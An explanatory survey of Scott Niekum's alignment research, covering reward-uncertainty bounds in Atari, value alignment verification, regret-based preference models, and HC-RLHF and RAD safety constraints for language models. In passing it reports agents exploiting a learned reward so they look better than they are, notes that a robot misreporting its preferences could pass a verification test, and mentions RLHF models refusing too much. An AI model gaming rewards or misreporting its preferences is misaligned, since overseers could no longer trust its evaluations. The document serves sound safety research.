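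Adding up rewards with a large neural network would still be slow if the whole network changed for every sample. The researchers therefore trained the network in advance and froze everything except its last layer. The frozen part, φ, turns the images on the screen into 64 numbers. The reward at a moment s is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the total for a demonstration τ is:

R(τ) = Σ w · φ(s) = w · Σ φ(s) = w · Φ(τ)

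The program calculates Φ(τ) once for each demonstration. To find the total rewards under new weights w, it then needs only 64 multiplications per demonstration, or 768 for all 12. It could generate 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

The frozen features have to contain whatever matters in the game, so besides predicting rankings, the network learned to reconstruct images, estimate the time between two moments, identify the action taken between them, and predict what would follow an action.

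To evaluate a policy, the researchers ran it 100 times, averaged its feature totals and multiplied them by every sampled set of weights to get a range of possible total rewards. Their bound was the 5th percentile of this range, which the true total should exceed with 95 per cent probability. They tested it on ordinary agents and on agents that did nothing, which in some games can survive for a very long time and collect a little learned reward at each step.

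| Game and policy | Actual score | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after extra rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: ordinary agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam Rider: does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | – |
| Breakout: ordinary agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout: trained on learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout: never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
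| Seaquest: ordinary agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest: does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent had the higher average and would have looked excellent on that measure alone, but its 5th-percentile bound was far below zero. Some of the sampled reward functions rewarded survival by itself and others did not, and almost 100,000 idle steps magnified the difference.

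In Breakout, the agent trained on the learned reward played far better than any demonstration, but its bound wrongly indicated that it was riskier than the agent that never released the ball. The demonstrations had not shown whether hitting the upper layers of bricks was good. After the researchers ranked one game by each agent alongside the original demonstrations, the bounds correctly indicated which agent was riskier.

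The bound failed completely in Seaquest, where even the idle agent's 5th percentile was more than 30 times the ordinary agent's. The samples were largely consistent with one another but wrong. The prior may have contributed, since it excluded reward functions that gave the worst demonstration a negative total. Adding one ranked example of idleness fixed the problem, but someone first had to think of testing an idle agent.

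In a Beam Rider test that cut off every policy after 2,000 steps, the bounds correctly rated an agent low when it survived by darting back and forth between the enemies' lines of fire. But they wrongly rated an agent trained on the learned reward above one trained on the actual score, even though the first earned only 649 points and the second earned 2,135. An agent trained to exploit a learned reward tends to look good when judged with the same samples.

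Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only under assumptions that include good features, accurate preferences and enough sampling to cover the plausible reward functions. With learned features, users don't have to list everything that matters, but the network may omit something important, and every sampled reward function would then omit it too. The researchers propose looking for ways to detect missing features, and training the network on more varied behaviour. The next paper cites Bayesian REX as a way to obtain features for tests of alignment.

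### Testing whether an agent's values match a person's

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020), which appeared at ICML in 2021, is about how a person could test whether a finished robot's values align with their own, even if they had no say in how it learned. Brown, who had by then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Niekum, Jordan Schneider of UT Austin and Anca Dragan of Berkeley. They looked for a test that would have few questions and work for any robot, without measuring its whole reward function.

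They call a policy π′ ε-aligned with a person's reward function R if its loss is at most ε from every starting state s:

V*(s) − V(π′, s) ≤ ε

Alignment is exact when ε is zero. The robot's reward function does not have to equal R, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

An exact test is possible if the robot always chooses the best action according to its own reward function, and if both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester must also know R and be able to ask about the robot's weights, rewards, expected totals or preferences between courses of action. For every situation, the tester compares an action that is best under R with one that is not:

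w′ · (Φ(best) − Φ(worse)) > 0

Here w′ contains the robot's weights, and Φ is the expected feature total after each action. If all these inequalities hold, the robot will never choose the worse action. Many of them are redundant, so the final test can be short. In one grid world, a robot had to cross white ground to reach a green goal while avoiding blue water, and two questions were enough to test it. One checked whether the robot preferred going to the goal to crossing more white squares, and the other checked whether it preferred white squares to water.

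If the tester can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random could choose correctly every time. With two possible actions per question, one of them right, it would pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts. The researchers tried three ways of choosing informative situations for this case, but such tests can only make a mistake less likely.

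They also proved that, if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment across all environments with the same states and reward function R. In every intermediate state of each test environment, the robot must choose between staying where it is and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Suppose the worst state is worth 0 to the person, the best is worth 1 and the current one is worth 0.6. With an allowed error of 0.05, the robot should stay in the environment where the gamble has a 55 per cent chance of reaching the best state, and gamble in the one where the chance is 65 per cent. If it does both, it values the current state at between 0.55 and 0.65.

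Most people cannot write down their reward function, so the researchers proposed collecting their preferences between examples of behaviour and turning these into a test. In a driving simulation, an artificial person answered 100 questions, and a test using six of them classified every reward function correctly. A pilot study with real human preferences produced a test that was 72 per cent accurate.

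Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption and defend it in three ways. Features can be very complex and can come from a neural network, as in Bayesian REX. Other researchers have developed robots that detect when their features cannot explain a person's input and ask for help with the missing ones. A test may still be useful when the features match only approximately, as the pilot study suggests. However, the proof does not cover approximate matches, and a network with complex features may still lack the one that a person cares about. The exact test also assumes that the robot answers truthfully, so a robot that misreported its preferences could pass. Niekum's group later returned to high-confidence guarantees, this time for language models.

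## The move to UMass Amherst and the SCALAR lab, since 2022

In September 2022, Niekum returned to UMass Amherst, where he had done his PhD. UMass Amherst's 12 August announcement, *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022), gave his field as machine learning and robotics and mentioned only one lab, PeARL. His own page now calls the group SCALAR, but in July 2026 his entry in UMass Amherst's college directory, *Scott Niekum*, still listed him as director of PeARL.

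The date of the renaming is undocumented. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) credits SCALAR in its acknowledgments, so the name was in use by then. That paper and later ones expand the name as "Safe, Correct, and Aligned", while Niekum's page has "Confident" instead of "Correct".

His focus had begun to change before he moved, as the talks on Niekum's CV show:

| Date | Title of talk |
|---|---|
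| Nov 2015 – Oct 2016 | Discovering Structure in Robotics Tasks via Demonstrations and Active Learning |
| Nov 2017 | Efficient and Safe Learning from Demonstration |
| Nov 2018 – Jan 2021 | Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics |
| July 2021 | Quantifying Risk and Value Alignment of Policies |
| June and Oct 2022 | The Role of Guarantees in Value Alignment |
| Feb 2023 | Models of human preference for learning reward functions |
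| July 2023 | Models of Human Preference for AI Alignment |

Niekum's papers had safety in their titles by 2017 and value alignment by July 2021, fourteen months before the move. The shift away from robotics was slower. His UMass Amherst publication list has five papers from robotics conferences in 2021, but only one from 2023 to 2025.

The lab's stated goal broadened in steps. An older version of Niekum's UMass Amherst page, which already used the SCALAR name, kept PeARL's three research questions but expanded its focus from personal robots to "robots and other learning agents." The goal on the current page covers AI systems in general.

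Some of the lab's funders are also new. PeARL relied mainly on the NSF and the US military. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) lists the NSF, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy as supporters of SCALAR. The last two are philanthropic funders of work on AI risk.

One reason to apply safety guarantees to language models may be that researchers can collect thousands of responses from a language model far more easily than thousands of attempts by a robot. In the abstract of his 2019 talk *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum noted that high-confidence methods had succeeded in areas with good models and plentiful data, while robotics remained difficult.

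Niekum had already worked with some of his new colleagues at UMass. He coauthored *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), on using data collected by other policies to predict how a policy would perform, with Philip Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva and other UMass researchers. Two doctoral students, Yaswanth Chittepu and Sylee Dandekar, joined him at UMass in autumn 2023, while three others continued their degrees at UT Austin.

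### Judging behaviour by regret

T-REX and Bayesian REX assume that people tend to prefer whichever stretch of behaviour earns more reward in total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge behaviour by its regret, or how far its choices fall short of the best available. Niekum was one of the researchers, along with Peter Stone of UT Austin. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

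regret = V*(start) − (total reward + V*(end))

V*(start) is the highest total reward anyone could earn from the clip's first moment onwards, and V*(end) is the same quantity from its last moment onwards. The probability of preferring one clip to another follows the same exponential formula as before, with negative regret in place of total reward.

In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash ends up with only a scrape. Suppose that the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash, and that the first car can no longer avoid crashing when its clip ends.

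| Clip | V*(start) | Total reward | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The reward-sum formula ranks the first clip higher because the crash has not happened yet, while the regret formula ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

If chance affects the results, regret depends on how good each action was on average, not on how it turned out. Someone who buys an overpriced lottery ticket has made a poor choice even if the ticket wins.

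Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences generated by the regret model are always enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The reward-sum model lacks this property. For example, a robot might lose one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Adding two points to every step wouldn't change the preferences that the reward-sum model predicts between clips of equal length, but the robot would now gain a point per step and do best by never reaching the goal.

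The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

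The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.69 for guessing. The gain is modest, since a loss of 0.57 roughly corresponds to giving each actual answer a probability of 57 per cent, and 0.62 to giving it 54 per cent.

The regret model was more useful when data were scarce. The researchers divided the preferences into sets and learned a reward function from each. With sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to improve the reward-sum model's performance, so the comparison was not biased against it.

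The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also takes a lot of computation, because a program has to work out the best achievable totals for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated these totals using a set of policies computed in advance. They suspected that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they use.

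In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Niekum and others examined what happens when people's preferences depend on regret but the learning program is designed as if they depend on total reward. The program then learns how each action compares with the best one and wrongly uses this as the reward.

### A safety test for language models

In standard RLHF, a language model trains on a single learned reward, so it can become more helpful at the expense of safety, or safer by refusing too much. Dai and colleagues separated the two goals in a 2023 method called Safe RLHF. They used people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness. The language model then learns to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit, although the finished model isn't guaranteed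 to meet that limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a guarantee. Niekum and Thomas jointly supervised the work. The method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Use the training set to produce a candidate model that is as helpful as possible within a deliberately strict limit on harm. The limit applies to the average cost plus a safety margin, which is larger when costs vary more. The margin is there because training checks the model against the same data again and again, which can make it look safer than it is.
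3. Have the candidate respond to the prompts in the safety set and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can go back to the original model.

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = m + t · s/√n

Here m is the average cost of the n responses, s is their standard deviation and t depends on the chosen confidence level. Suppose the average is −0.10, the standard deviation is 0.8, the limit is 0 and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence. With 400 responses, t is about 1.65 and the bound is −0.10 + 1.65 × 0.8/20, or about −0.03, so the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is about +0.03 and the model fails. It would need about 175 responses to pass.

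Chittepu and colleagues proved that, at this confidence level, the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. If the costs fall within a known range, Hoeffding's inequality provides a different bound that doesn't require this assumption.

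The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts could become more common after release, or that users could rephrase them to avoid detection. They leave this problem to future work.

Another limitation is that HC-RLHF measures harm only by the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives dangerous medical advice a low score, a language model that offers such advice can pass the safety test, however large the safety set is. Brown and Niekum's 2018 bounds considered many reward functions that could explain a person's behaviour, whereas HC-RLHF relies on a single cost model and allows only for the chance that the safety set is unrepresentative.

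The researchers tested HC-RLHF on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained one version of Llama 3.2 3B with HC-RLHF and another with Safe RLHF, then had GPT-4 compare the two versions' responses to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. The difference in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference in harmlessness at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally harmless.

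To test the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times on the smallest model and allowed a 10 per cent chance of failure. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, that would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not measure how well the test catches unsafe ones. The strict limit during training may have been enough by itself to make the models safe.

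They also tested both methods on Llama 3.2 3B at five increasingly strict cost limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran only one trial at each limit, which is too few to establish how often either method fails.

### Looking beyond the average

Even with a reliable bound on the average cost, a model can occasionally produce a response with a very high cost. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) therefore used the whole distribution of costs.

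Their method, RAD, arranges the costs of the new model's responses from lowest to highest and does the same for a reference model, the version before safety training. The new model is safer in a strong sense, known as first-order stochastic dominance, if its cost is no higher at any percentile. During training, RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

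Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) are the two models' costs at percentile q, and κ is the required improvement, which the researchers set to 10. The weights w(q) determine which percentiles matter most. A developer of a medical chatbot might weight only the most harmful responses, while one more concerned with the average could weight all percentiles equally.

This requirement alone does not rule out a worse tail, because the formula counts percentiles that improve and ignores those that get worse. Suppose the new model's cost is 20 lower across the bottom 99 per cent of the distribution and 500 higher in the top 1 per cent. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, well above 10. The risk reduction that Chittepu and colleagues proved shrinks by the weighted amount of any such worsening. They expect this amount to approach zero by the end of training, but the requirement does not guarantee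 that it will.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, three times each. The cost model judged whether responses to ordinary test prompts were safe. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties.

| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful than Safe RLHF |
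|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, near one percentile only (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, highest costs only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
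| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Two of the seven versions of RAD produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more. Linear weights gained only one percentage point, less than the variation between runs. The results are stronger for the other four versions, which all emphasise high costs. Power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage on HarmBench, which provides useful evidence because the prompts were new and the judge was not the cost model that RAD had trained against.

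The version of RAD that put weight only on the highest costs had the largest share of safe responses, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and its responses usually got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. RAD also has no held-out safety test, so unlike HC-RLHF, it does not limit the chance of producing an unsafe model.

Some failures are so rare that they may not appear in a safety test. An existing method forecasts them by extrapolating from the worst results in a small test, but it can underestimate the danger if the test doesn't include a rare type of harmful prompt. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned models to make these forecasts more accurate while reducing the risk of failure. The squared forecast error fell about 60-fold for a small language model that had to keep a password secret, and 14-fold for an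 agent in a grid world. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial.

### Robotics, teaching and public views

Niekum still works on robotics. According to his UMass Amherst page, he is now a full professor, a core member of the university's robotics group and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics. A gift from Amazon funded the work on *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*.

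His teaching has moved in the same direction as his research. His graduate course CS 690S was called "Human-Centric Machine Learning" in spring 2024 and "AI Alignment" by 2026. The *CS 690S* syllabus (Niekum, 2026) starts with imitation learning, reward hacking and IRL, then covers RLHF, human preference models and performance guarantees. Later classes are on interpretability, deception and ways to supervise systems whose work is hard for people to check. Students can use generative AI for everything except the in-class quizzes.

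Niekum also co-founded the Reinforcement Learning Conference, which first met in August 2024. HC-RLHF appeared there the following year. In July 2024, he helped organise a workshop on models of human feedback for AI alignment at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Niekum argues on his Future of Life Institute page that fixes added after an AI system is built are unlikely to solve every safety problem. He would rather address many of these problems during design, for example with learning methods that account for risk or models that are easy to audit. By the time many harms appear, he writes, "it will be too late to change the basic technologies" behind them. HC-RLHF and RAD only partly follow this approach, because they build safety into fine-tuning but start with a language model that another organisation has already designed and trained.
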